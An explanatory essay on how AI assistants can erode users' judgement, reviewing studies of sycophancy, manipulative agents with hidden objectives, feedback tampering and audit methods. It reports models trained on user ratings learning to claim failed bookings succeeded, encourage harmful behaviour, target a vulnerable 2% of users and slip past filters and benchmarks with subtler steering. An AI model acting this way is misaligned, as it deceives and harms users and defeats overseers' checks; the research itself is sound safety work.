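The study defines disempowerment by what happens to users' beliefs, values and actions, not by their capacities. Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that someone can be disempowered in this sense with every ability intact. For example, a user who hastily sends a letter that misstates her views has suffered an action distortion, but she may be able to write a better one tomorrow.

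Each rating also covers a single conversation. Suppose the heart patient asks an assistant to choose between two drugs, and Owen asks it to choose his pension. Both hand over an important decision, and a classifier given only those exchanges can't distinguish the two kinds of deference. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring is often harmless and that they would need many sessions with the same person to see effects build up.

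Anthropic reports that users mostly asked for these answers, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and accepted them with little resistance. It describes this as people giving up their agency voluntarily. That may be true of many of them, but it doesn't show whether an assistant that always supplied a verdict had made them more likely to ask for the next one.

Some users did object, telling Claude that they should have listened to their intuition or that it had made them do stupid things. Their judgement was evidently good enough to find fault with the assistant, at least after they could see the damage to a relationship.

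### Flattery that people call objective

In the Claude conversations, the assistant most often risked distorting a user's beliefs by agreeing with her, and it seldom invented facts. AI researchers call the tendency to agree and flatter sycophancy, and Cheng and colleagues have tested its effects on people in experiments.

A study published in *Science* in March 2026 compared 11 leading AI models with human respondents and found that the models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than the humans. According to Requarth, participants trusted the sycophantic answers more and were more likely to return to the models that gave them. They often described these models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models had only repeated the participant's view. An earlier version of the study, from 2025, looked at real conflicts between people, and Sharma and colleagues summarise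 its finding as a reduced willingness to make up.

These results concern a person's opinion of her adviser, which affects her opinion of herself. If Ruth tells her assistant that her sister is jealous of her savings and it agrees, she will probably count this as a second, independent opinion. If she then answers a survey question about whether her decisions are her own, she can sincerely say that she checks them with someone objective. However, being less willing to apologise after an argument is weak evidence that a person's judgement has suffered, because it is a change in intention that she might reverse the next morning.

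### Advisers with a hidden objective

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, built two assistants with instructions to mislead their users, unlike the assistants in the Claude conversations and the flattery experiments. They randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional problems, and within each group to one of three agents based on GPT-4o. The first was a neutral agent that tried to help. The second had a hidden objective to earn points by steering the person towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same objective and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt and false urgency.

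Each participant worked through three invented situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might not exist, or might be cheap to buy but require an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to the agent, and rated the options again. All three agents had information about the participant's personality traits.

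| | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option | Called the agent helpful | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral agent | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial, hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial, hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral agent | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
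| Emotional, hidden objective | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden objective and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures for two of the financial groups, 62.3% for the hidden objective and 35.8% for the neutral agent, but the gap between the groups is large in both sets of figures.

This experiment has a neutral group, which allows a comparison that the autocomplete figures don't. In the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option about 30 percentage points more often with the plain hidden-objective agent than with the neutral one, but the share who called the agent helpful differed by less than one point. Knowing whether a participant found the agent helpful would therefore hardly improve a guess about which of the two she had talked to.

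That is close to the worst case described earlier, but the sample was small. With about 39 people in each group, the true difference in helpfulness could plausibly be 15 points in either direction. Calling an agent helpful is also different from saying that one's choices were one's own. Finally, every scenario was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing if they picked the wrong tracker.

### People who notice

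The last column of the table is counterevidence. Some participants brought up hidden motives without being asked, especially in the financial problems. Nobody who had used the neutral financial agent did so, which made a complaint about a financial agent good evidence of manipulation. These complaints did not come mostly from people who hadn't been harmed, the possibility raised earlier.

Without being asked directly about hidden motives, 71% of the people who faced the most suspicious-looking agent expressed no suspicion of them. A direct question might have drawn out more suspicion, or put the idea into people's heads.

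In the financial problems, about 11 people noticed something when the agent used the tactics, compared with about 5 when it didn't, and the tactics didn't lead more people to harmful choices. A difference of six people could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the crude sales tactics made the agent easier to spot and no more effective, so a developer who selected agents for high sales and few complaints would end up with the one that didn't use them.

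People can also resist influence when they know what to look for. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. In the stronger of two versions of the treatment, they also rated it about 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to repeat the conversation. Their reports moved in the same direction as the actual influence, as they should if self-reports are to help detect it.

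Suspicion helped there, though a warning did nothing against autocomplete. This may be because a chatbot that argues with someone gives her a position to argue against, whereas an autocomplete user is busy composing her own. Knowing that a machine is involved doesn't seem to be enough to protect people. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, political messages written by AI moved readers' support for a policy by nearly 10 points out of 100. Almost 95% of readers who saw an AI label believed it, yet the messages moved readers who saw it only about one point less than readers who saw a human-author label, a difference small enough to be chance.

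### Reasons that lower felt autonomy

People can rate their autonomy slightly lower when an AI gives them detailed reasons, even though manipulation can leave such ratings unharmed. In *The Transparency Paradox*, 557 business students made decisions for an organisation with recommendations from an AI. Students who saw a detailed rationale for each recommendation rated their autonomy at 3.73 on average, against 3.84 for those who saw a minimal explanation.

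This difference is tiny. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the total variation distance between them is about 0.08, and someone guessing from a student's score which version she had used would be right about 54% of the time. The effect also reversed among students who were more open to new experience, and it disappeared by the age of 23 to 25. Subgroup patterns like these often fail to reappear in new samples.

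Still, the direction of the result is a problem for a developer who uses felt autonomy as a target. An assistant that shows Ruth why it prefers a fund gives her something to check, but perhaps also makes her feel that it has done her thinking for her. If she sees only the fund's name, she may feel freer because she supplies the reasons herself. The experiment supports the claim that felt autonomy can change independently of the quality of the reasons a person receives. It doesn't show that the students with short explanations made worse decisions, and because no group worked alone, it can't show whether the AI raised or lowered anyone's sense of autonomy overall.

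### Erosion over months

Most of the evidence so far concerns influence during one session. The second premise, that manipulation can erode judgement, needs evidence about the decisions people make after the session.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closer to showing that AI can erode judgement, though only in a narrow skill. Participants looked at 12 faces and said whether the group seemed more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own, which they did on about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed. Because participants always answered first, the researchers could measure their unaided judgement. They report that contact with the AI made it more biased. Judging faces is very different from choosing a pension, but in this task the AI changed how people judged as well as what they chose.

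*Borrowed or kept?* describes an experiment that tests reasoning more directly. Participants write a baseline essay alone, a second essay with AI in one of three assigned ways, and a third on a new topic without AI. They start the third essay within minutes of their last use of the AI, so it measures what they carry over immediately and can't show the effects of six months of use.

Two randomised trials from 2025 studied sustained use of AI. Kirk and colleagues looked at relationships between people and AI, and Luettgau and colleagues looked at personal advice, which people readily followed. Sharma and colleagues report that neither trial found lasting benefits for well-being or psychosocial health. This gives reason to doubt that satisfied users must be better off, but it doesn't show what happened to their judgement, because a person's well-being can stay level whether her judgement gets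 worse or improves.

None of the studies described here has followed the erosion of judgement over months. Requarth wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to look for shifts the scientists hadn't noticed. Dolan reports that nobody knows whether the autocomplete effect lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

How much of each shift in opinion fades affects how far repeated essays can move someone. Suppose each weekly essay moves a reader half a point on a five-point scale. If half of the accumulated shift fades before the next essay, she will never end up more than one point from where she started. If none of it fades, she will go from "not sure" to the end of the scale in four weeks. The existing experiments fit both possibilities.

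A trial that could settle this for assistants like Ruth's would need a baseline, random assignment, and a second test of unaided decisions several months later. It would also need people's self-assessments both times, because the third premise compares those with their judgement. Using a deliberately manipulative assistant for that long would be hard to justify. Sabour and colleagues screened out vulnerable people, used only hypothetical choices, and explained everything to participants immediately afterwards. Long trials will therefore probably have to compare ordinary commercial assistants, whose effects may be smaller and whose objectives the researchers won't control.

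## What happens when an AI is trained on users' ratings

Ratings that miss manipulation do limited harm if a developer only reads them. But if the developer trains an assistant on them, the assistant will learn to do whatever raises the ratings, even where the ratings are wrong.

### How the error becomes an incentive

Training on ratings is a loop. Ruth asks her assistant about a fund, and it gives one of several possible answers. The answer changes her a little, perhaps by teaching her something about charges or by making her surer of her instincts, and she rates it after that change. Training then makes the assistant more likely to give the kind of answer she rated highly, and both she and the assistant are slightly different when the next round begins.

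We can split a rating into two parts,

$$r = a + e$$

where $a$ reflects what the developer wants to know, such as how much the answer helped Ruth to decide well, and $e$ is the error. Training raises $r$ and has no separate access to $a$. Suppose an answer that explains a fund's charges raises $a$ by 0.2 and leaves $e$ alone, while one that praises Ruth's eye for value lowers $a$ by 0.3 and raises $e$ by 0.6. The praise gets the better rating, by 0.3 to 0.2, so training will produce more of it.

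Rating errors that the assistant can cause matter much more than random ones, because training reinforces the answers that cause them, while random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of ratings.

Training on users' ratings can make an assistant more flattering without anyone intending it. If one variant of the assistant happens to pay slightly more compliments and gets slightly better ratings, training reinforces the habit. In much the same way, a gardener who saves seed from his sweetest tomatoes gets sweeter tomatoes.

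### Three months or twelve

Some kinds of influence lower ratings before they raise them. Suppose a developer asks users to rate an assistant from 1 to 7 every month and trains its policy, the rule for what it does in each situation, to maximise the total. An honest policy earns 5.5 a month. A manipulative policy tells users that their friends give bad advice. It earns 5.0 a month for the first two months, while users resent this, and 6.5 a month afterwards, when they have come to rely on the assistant alone. A third policy flatters everyone. It earns 6.0 in the first month and 5.2 a month after that, once users tire of the compliments.

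| Months counted | Honest | Manipulative | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| 12 | 66.0 | 75.0 | 63.2 |

The horizon is the period over which training adds up the ratings. The honest and manipulative policies tie at three months, and at twelve months the manipulative one leads 75 to 66. A developer could remove the reward for manipulation by counting only the first month, but then the flattering policy would score highest. With these invented numbers, the honest policy never leads outright. With other numbers it would lead for a few months, but the developer would have to know those numbers to choose the right horizon.

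Many training methods have no fixed end date and instead give later rewards less weight. In this example, the manipulative policy beats the honest one in the long run if each month's reward gets more than about 58% of the weight of the previous month's.

A training method with a short horizon may also be part of a process with a longer one. If a developer tests several versions and keeps the one with the best ratings after a year, the whole process has a one-year horizon, even if each version learned only from immediate reactions.

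### When the person who rates can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues drop the usual assumption that a person's preferences stay fixed. In their model, a person's state of mind $\theta$ includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action $a_t$ affects both the next situation and her next state of mind:

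$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability of moving to situation $s_{t+1}$ and state of mind $\theta_{t+1}$, given the current ones and the action. If the person rates each step as it happens, a system that maximises her ratings over a horizon $H$ maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $R_{\theta_t}$ is the value she assigns to a step given her state of mind at the time. The sum counts her ratings the same way before and after she has changed.

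Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one the system shows him at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the system therefore maximizes his total ratings by converting him. Bob would originally have wanted the system never to do this, but once converted he would want it always to continue.

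They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible states of mind, where the system can irreversibly switch the person from one to the other and the outcome of every action is certain. If the long-run average rating available after the switch is higher than any available without it, then maximising ratings over a long enough horizon requires causing the switch. The example above meets this condition, because 6.5 is more than 5.5.

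The result doesn't show whether the switch is bad. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's way of evaluating things develops with and without the system, so teaching counts as influence too. They point out that the same mathematics can describe a different situation in which the same influence looks desirable. For example, an assistant might make Ruth work out every fund's charges herself. She might find this tiresome for two months and be grateful afterwards, and her ratings could then be 5.0, 5.0 and 6.5, the same as the manipulative policy's. A developer who shortened the horizon to stop manipulation would stop this assistant as well.

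It is also unsafe to count only the ratings a user would give in one state of mind. If only her initial state counts, the system has an incentive to keep her in it. If Bob began as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, pulling him back if he started to have doubts. If only her final state counts, the system can change her in ways she would have objected to at the start, provided that she approves in the end. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences resembles this second rule, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

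Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Each either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that it often stops the system from acting. Their examples are tiny, and they assume that the designer already knows how people's minds change. This assumption strengthens their negative conclusion, since a real designer would know less. However, they remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

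### Tampering with the feedback

Alignment researchers also call this kind of influence "feedback tampering". *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines it as influencing the users who train a reward model. A reward model is a program that predicts how people would rate something, and its predictions are used as the AI's score during training.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) say in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. A system can meet this definition without understanding its situation. They also note that competence often comes before comprehension.

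The main example is a small grid in which an agent should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. At the start, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. A user standing on the grid will correct the reward function if the agent passes, but the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will change the function so that rocks and diamonds both earn a point, then collect both, because this earns more reward than doing the task the user wanted.

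In the grid, the user's correction is always right, so the agent has a reason to avoid her. Ruth's assistant would not need to avoid her, because her corrections would have changed. If she has come to think that fund charges don't matter, asking her for feedback will only confirm the mistake.

Everitt and colleagues also show that nobody can identify tampering from the agent's behaviour and rewards alone. Someone must first specify which influences on the reward are legitimate, such as a user's correction. Telling the demanding tutor from the manipulator when their ratings are identical also requires deciding which influences on those ratings are legitimate.

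Sharma and colleagues connect their study to a broader threat that Paul Christiano described in 2019 as "you get what you measure". In his example, a system can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count. It can't learn this way to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Christiano worries that methods for pursuing easily measured goals will improve much faster than methods for pursuing harder-to-measure ones, until human reasoning has little influence on where society goes. He expects people to notice and repair bad measures for a while, but thinks this task could eventually become too complex for them.

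Christiano's account is a forecast about whole societies, based on argument rather than experiments. Feedback tampering is another reason to expect the repairs to fail sooner, because the system may have changed the judgement of the people who would have to notice a bad measure.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round of training, the researchers collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again on the new ratings, until the ratings stopped rising.

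They used four kinds of conversation:

- **Booking:** A user asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error she couldn't see. The model learned to tell her that the booking had succeeded.
- **Therapy:** Users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse, and the model learned to encourage it.
- **Politics:** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.
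- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. The booking users didn't notice the deception and praised the model for a ticket that didn't exist. The advice conversations come closest to the full loop. The model changed what users did, and they rated its later messages more highly because they had enjoyed the result. But Williams and colleagues wrote that enjoyment into the simulation, and they call this set-up unrealistic.

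They also reduced the share of users who reward harmful answers to 2% in the therapy conversations. The model learned to identify those users from background information and gave them harmful answers, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the background information didn't describe these users as gullible.

A hypothetical example shows how an AI can raise its approval by treating a small minority of users differently. Suppose encouragement gets a thumbs up from 90% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others, while sound advice gets one from 40% of vulnerable users and 70% of the others. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone sound advice earns 69.4% approval, and giving everyone encouragement earns 21.4%. Encouraging only the vulnerable users earns 70.4%, the highest score available. The developer would see approval rise by one percentage point and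 would probably consider it an improvement.

Standard tests would not have detected the problem either. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on public tests for flattery and toxic language, because those tests didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful answers.

Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the assistant stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at recognising this subtler behaviour.

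### How well those results have held up

These experiments used models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. No real person took part, and training covered only one or two exchanges at a time. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The experiments did not simulate a user's judgement eroding over months. Apart from the advice conversations, the study mostly shows that models can exploit users who are already easy to please, and it provides much less evidence about whether models can make users easy to please.

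Williams and colleagues answer that their result needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Sharma and colleagues later found that real users gave above-average approval to conversations with disempowerment potential. This makes it more plausible that a small minority would reward harmful answers, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from those ratings.

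Developers commonly train a preference model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model favours disempowering answers, such as a verdict on a moral question that the user ought to settle for herself.

They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering responses and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. For each, they sampled 32 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Opus classified every response as disempowering or not. They then used best-of-N sampling, taking N responses and keeping the one that the preference model scored highest. A larger N selects more strongly for responses with high scores. If preference models score disempowering responses much higher than others, the selected responses should be disempowering more often as N rises.

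With a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, the rate of disempowering responses did not change substantially. The researchers compared this with two artificial selectors, which show how far selection could have moved the rate. One always chose a disempowering response when it could, and the other always avoided them. For example, if each response has a 10% chance of being disempowering, a set of 32 responses will contain at least one for the first selector to choose about 97% of the time.

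This result is evidence against the strongest form of the worry, that any training on human preferences steadily pushes assistants towards taking over people's judgement. The standard model showed no such push, even on conversations chosen to provoke it. But it didn't protect users either, since it sometimes preferred a disempowering answer when a better one was available.

Several features of the experiment limit what we can conclude. The preference model had learned to score honesty and harmlessness highly, so its scores didn't measure user approval alone. Choosing among 32 responses also applies less pressure than repeated training, because it can only select answers that the assistant already gives fairly often. Nobody in the experiment changed over time, so it tested preferences for single answers, but not what happens when a changed user does the rating.

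The classifier was also noisy. It sometimes gave different labels to responses with no apparent difference, or to identical advice because one version added "but you know best". Random errors like the first can hide a small trend. If the classifier mislabels a fifth of the responses in each category, a real increase of 10 percentage points will look like 6.

Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often also train assistants on synthetic data, which AI systems generate from written principles for how the assistant should behave. A principle such as "help the user reach her own view" stays the same even if users stop minding when the assistant ignores it, so it can counteract the loop in a way that ratings can't. But human feedback remains central to training, and a person or a model still has to judge whether an answer follows the principle. Williams and colleagues tried different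 versions of a filter, including one that used a written list of principles, and no version worked best everywhere. Today's models are more capable judges than the small one they used, which may make such principles easier to enforce.

### Penalising lost agency

The penalty for lost agency that Mitelut and colleagues propose could counter the incentive to manipulate, depending on how the developer measures agency.

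Suppose that in the twelve-month example, the manipulative policy lowers its users' actual agency by two points on a scale from 1 to 7, starting in the third month. The developer subtracts any fall in agency since the start from each month's rating. The honest assistant sometimes shows people how much they have delegated to it, which leaves their agency unchanged but makes them report 0.3 points less of it every month. The manipulated users report no loss.

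| Twelve-month total | Honest | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 66.0 | 75.0 |
| Penalty for actual loss of agency | 66.0 | 55.0 |
| Penalty for reported loss of agency | 62.4 | 75.0 |

A penalty based on actual agency makes the honest policy the better one. Basing the penalty on users' reports instead is worse than having no penalty. The honest assistant loses points for telling people something true about themselves, and the manipulative policy's lead grows from 9.0 points to 12.6.

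Such a penalty can still remove clumsy manipulation. If an assistant leaves people feeling pushed around, their answers will lower its score and training will discourage that behaviour. But suppose that, before training, half of the manipulative policies lower users' reports and half don't. Training against the reports removes the first half, which the questionnaire could have exposed, and leaves only policies that can't be detected from the reports. The same thing happened in the booking experiment, where the filter removed obvious lies and the model turned to subtler steering.

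Mitelut and colleagues would leave the measuring to AI systems, but they also suggest hard limits on how much a system may influence people's values. Carroll and colleagues examine a strict version, under which a person's way of evaluating things must develop exactly as it would have without the system. In most of their examples, only a system that does nothing can comply. The limit would rule out an assistant that talked Ruth out of asking friends for advice, but also one that taught her to care about charges.

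Everitt and colleagues also describe judging a system by the feedback a person would have given if the system had followed a fixed, safe policy that influences her as little as possible. Ruth's assistant would then gain nothing by changing her standards, because the ratings would come from a hypothetical Ruth whose standards it hadn't changed. The developer would have to predict those ratings, perhaps from similar people who use a plain assistant. The method can also ignore good changes of mind. If Ruth learns from her assistant that charges matter, the hypothetical Ruth may still not care about them.

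A simpler precaution is to keep the autonomy questionnaire out of training and use it only to check finished assistants. It would still detect the clumsy manipulators that training on it would have removed. But if the developer keeps rejecting versions that score badly until one scores well, the developer is selecting for high scores by hand, as training would have done automatically.

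## What third-party audits can detect

Even when the questionnaire is kept out of training, it can't detect that a manipulator has eroded the user's judgement, because the answers still come from the user. A third-party audit uses evidence other than the user's answers. For example, Ruth's sister can report that Ruth has stopped reading the small print, whatever Ruth thinks of her own judgement.

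The bound on self-reports also applies to reports from relatives. If people with eroded judgement look the same to their relatives as everyone else does, asking the relatives won't reveal whose judgement has been eroded.

| What the auditor examines | Evidence | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | What relatives, doctors and other witnesses have seen | Has she changed, and did someone's influence change her? | A finding about one person |
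| The conversation | Transcripts | Do they contain manipulation or surrendered judgement? | A flag on a conversation or a user |
| The system | Its answers to test users | Does it behave as a written standard requires? | A score for the system |

### Asking the family

Doctors who treat dementia have long had to question someone besides the patient. People with dementia often rate their memory and everyday abilities higher than their relatives do, partly because of anosognosia, a lack of awareness of their own impairment. In one common questionnaire, the IQCODE, a relative compares the patient now with ten years earlier on 16 points, including handling financial matters and making everyday decisions. A 2014 Cochrane review by Quinn and colleagues pooled studies of people living in the community and found that the questionnaire identified about 80% of those who had dementia and correctly ruled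 out dementia in about 84% of those who didn't.

Quinn and colleagues could calculate these figures because doctors can diagnose dementia by other means. Eroded judgement has no comparable diagnosis, so nobody knows how many cases a sister would catch.

A disagreement between a person's self-report and someone else's report about them is hard to interpret without an independent check. People with dementia usually rate their quality of life higher than their family carers rate it, and carers tend to give lower ratings when they are depressed or exhausted. The gap may therefore come from the patient's lack of awareness, the carer's exhaustion, or different ideas of a good life.

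Ruth's sister has similar limits. She may resent the assistant for taking her place, and she sees only part of Ruth's life. The four friends who might have filled in the rest no longer hear about Ruth's money. When an assistant isolates its user, fewer people can see what it is doing.

### Courts and undue influence

For centuries, courts have had to decide whether someone who knowingly gave away her property did so freely. In *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807), a widow had transferred property to a clergyman who managed her affairs. Lord Eldon held that the court had to ask "how the intention was produced", not only whether she knew what she was doing. A donor's sincere statement that she wanted to make the gift therefore doesn't settle the case.

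English courts can infer undue influence when a donor placed her trust in the other party and the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then produce evidence that she acted freely, for example that she took independent advice. California courts consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's authority and tactics, and the fairness of the result. An unfair result isn't enough on its own to prove undue influence. None of these rules requires the alleged victim to agree that anyone influenced her, so a court can find undue influence even if she denies it.

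In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious order and given it almost everything she owned. The order's rules forbade her to consult outsiders without permission. She stayed for several years without making any complaint that a court could hear, and sued only about six years after she left. The Court of Appeal accepted that the order's influence could have entitled her to recover what remained of the money, but she lost because she had waited too long.

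A court that treated Ruth's assistant like a human adviser would notice that she trusts it with her money and bought an expensive fund on its recommendation. It could then expect the developer to show that she had independent advice. But courts are slow and expensive, and they mostly examine large single transactions, whereas Ruth may have lost her judgement through hundreds of small ones. The relatives who bring such cases often stand to inherit. No independent record shows who was under undue influence, so nobody can calculate how often courts get it wrong.

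### Reading the conversations

Transcripts let an auditor examine how Ruth reached a decision without relying on her memory or her sister's. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes three questions that an auditor could use. Did the user have real alternatives? Did she decide for reasons of her own? Could she have disagreed? The questions are about how the decision was made because even a coerced person may state her decision firmly.

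An auditor could easily answer the question about disagreement from Owen's transcripts, because his assistant made disagreeing possible but unpleasant. Ruth rarely objects, so her transcripts may contain nothing to assess. In her case, the auditor could open a test account, raise the objections she never raised, and see how the assistant responds.

To judge whether alternatives were available, the auditor has to know what the assistant left out. A transcript in which the assistant compares three expensive funds looks balanced to a reader who doesn't know that a cheap one exists.

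The question about reasons is the hardest to answer, because people properly take most of their reasons from someone else, as the heart patient took hers from a cardiologist. If Ruth repeats an argument from one of the assistant's messages, she may have understood it or merely copied it. It would be better evidence of understanding if, in a later conversation, she used the argument against one of the assistant's own recommendations.

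Xu and colleagues present their framework as an ethical proposal and don't test how reliably anyone can apply it. Evidence from a related task is discouraging. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two of the researchers independently labelled manipulative tactics in 100 replies from an AI agent instructed to manipulate. Their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a language model did the same task, its agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, little better than chance.

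### Warning people during the conversation

To identify the tactics another way, the researchers had the agent plan which tactic to use before it wrote each reply. Their interface, DISARM, read the plan, so they could test what happens if users learn about manipulation while it is going on.

In the study, 488 people sought advice from the same agent on a topic of their choice. The agent had a hidden harmful objective, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Of these people, 238 also had DISARM, which showed a notice after the agent's third reply warning that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users could open a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the motive it might serve.

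Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a statement was. Their ratings moved towards the agent's position by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. Participants with DISARM also trusted the agent's intentions less, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0.

The warnings lowered people's intention to follow the advice by about 0.5 standard deviations, but lowered their trust in the agent's intentions by more than 0.8. Confidence in the rated belief rose by about 11 points in both groups, so it could not be used to tell who had received help. Even when they could see the tags, people did not resist in about 40% of their messages and challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5%.

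This is good evidence that accurate warnings can limit a shift in belief within one session. It is weaker evidence that they improve judgement, because nobody in the experiment received the same warnings while talking to an honest agent. People may have learned to spot manipulation, or they may have stopped believing the agent. An interface that made users equally suspicious of good advice would also have reduced the shift. Outside the experiment, a manipulative system is unlikely to list its tactics, so DISARM would need the kind of text classifier that performed poorly.

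### Why most flagged users would be unaffected

Suppose somebody builds a much better classifier. It flags 90% of users whose judgement an assistant has eroded (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of everyone else (its specificity). If the assistant has affected 1 user in 1,000, the results for 100,000 users would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 90 | 10 | 100 |
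| Unaffected | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged users, or about 1.8%, are affected. A flagged user is still about 18 times as likely to be affected as a user picked at random, so the classifier has narrowed the search. But anyone who treated a flag as a diagnosis would be wrong about 98% of the time. For half of the flagged users to be affected, the specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

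A second audit helps if its errors are independent of the first's. With the same accuracy, it would also flag 81 of the 90 affected users and about 250 of the 4,995 unaffected users the first audit flagged, so about 24% of users flagged twice would be affected. If it repeated the first audit's mistakes, the figure would stay at 1.8%.

The prevalence of erosion matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. If the assistant had affected 1 user in 10, two-thirds of the flagged users would be affected. A developer could also compare this assistant with a harmless one by counting flags, since the classifier would flag 13.5% of this assistant's users and 5% of the harmless one's. With about 180 users of each assistant, the comparison would detect that difference roughly four times in five. If the assistant had affected 1 user in 1,000, the two rates would be 5.085% and 5%, and detecting the difference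 as reliably would take about a million users of each. Even then, the comparison would fail if the classifier flagged one assistant's users slightly more often because of how they wrote.

### Testing the system without the user

Auditors can avoid diagnosing anyone by testing the assistant itself. For Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, human agency is a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through her actions. They tested how far 20 AI models support it in six ways:

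| Dimension | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for crucial information the user left out | 12.8% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Accepts a user's unusual values | 41.6% |
| Correct Misinformation | Points out a false statement in the user's message | 30.7% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 38.7% |
| Encourage Learning | Helps a student without giving the answer away | 30.5% |
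| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 37.2% |

For each dimension, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 imaginary user messages and scored their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups of similar messages, and used the most typical message from each group. Another OpenAI model, o3, marked each answer by starting at ten points and deducting some for each fault on a list. An answer that gave a student the complete solution, for instance, lost seven points.

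The researchers also asked 468 people to mark 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3 agreed with the average human mark at 0.58, while a typical person agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. This made o3 a reasonable stand-in for the group, but much less so on Encourage Learning, where its agreement was 0.29. Both o3 and GPT-4.1 were also among the models tested. GPT-4.1 gained little from having written the questions on important decisions, since it scored only 3.5% on them.

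Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but came last on Avoid Value Manipulation, with 23.3%. In these tests, a user might care deeply about palindromic numbers and have to choose between one and more money. A model lost marks if it steered her towards the money. But a friend who mentions the money is giving her a reason, which isn't manipulation as defined here. A low score may therefore reflect a disagreement about how an adviser should behave. Similarly, some experienced users would rather have a quick answer based on a guess than a clarifying question.

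Small additions to a prompt can also change a model's score. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% for asking clarifying questions, about twice as high as its nearest rivals, but almost any addition to the user's message, even a word limit, lowered its score. A company that builds a financial assistant on a high-scoring model and adds its own instructions can't assume the score still applies.

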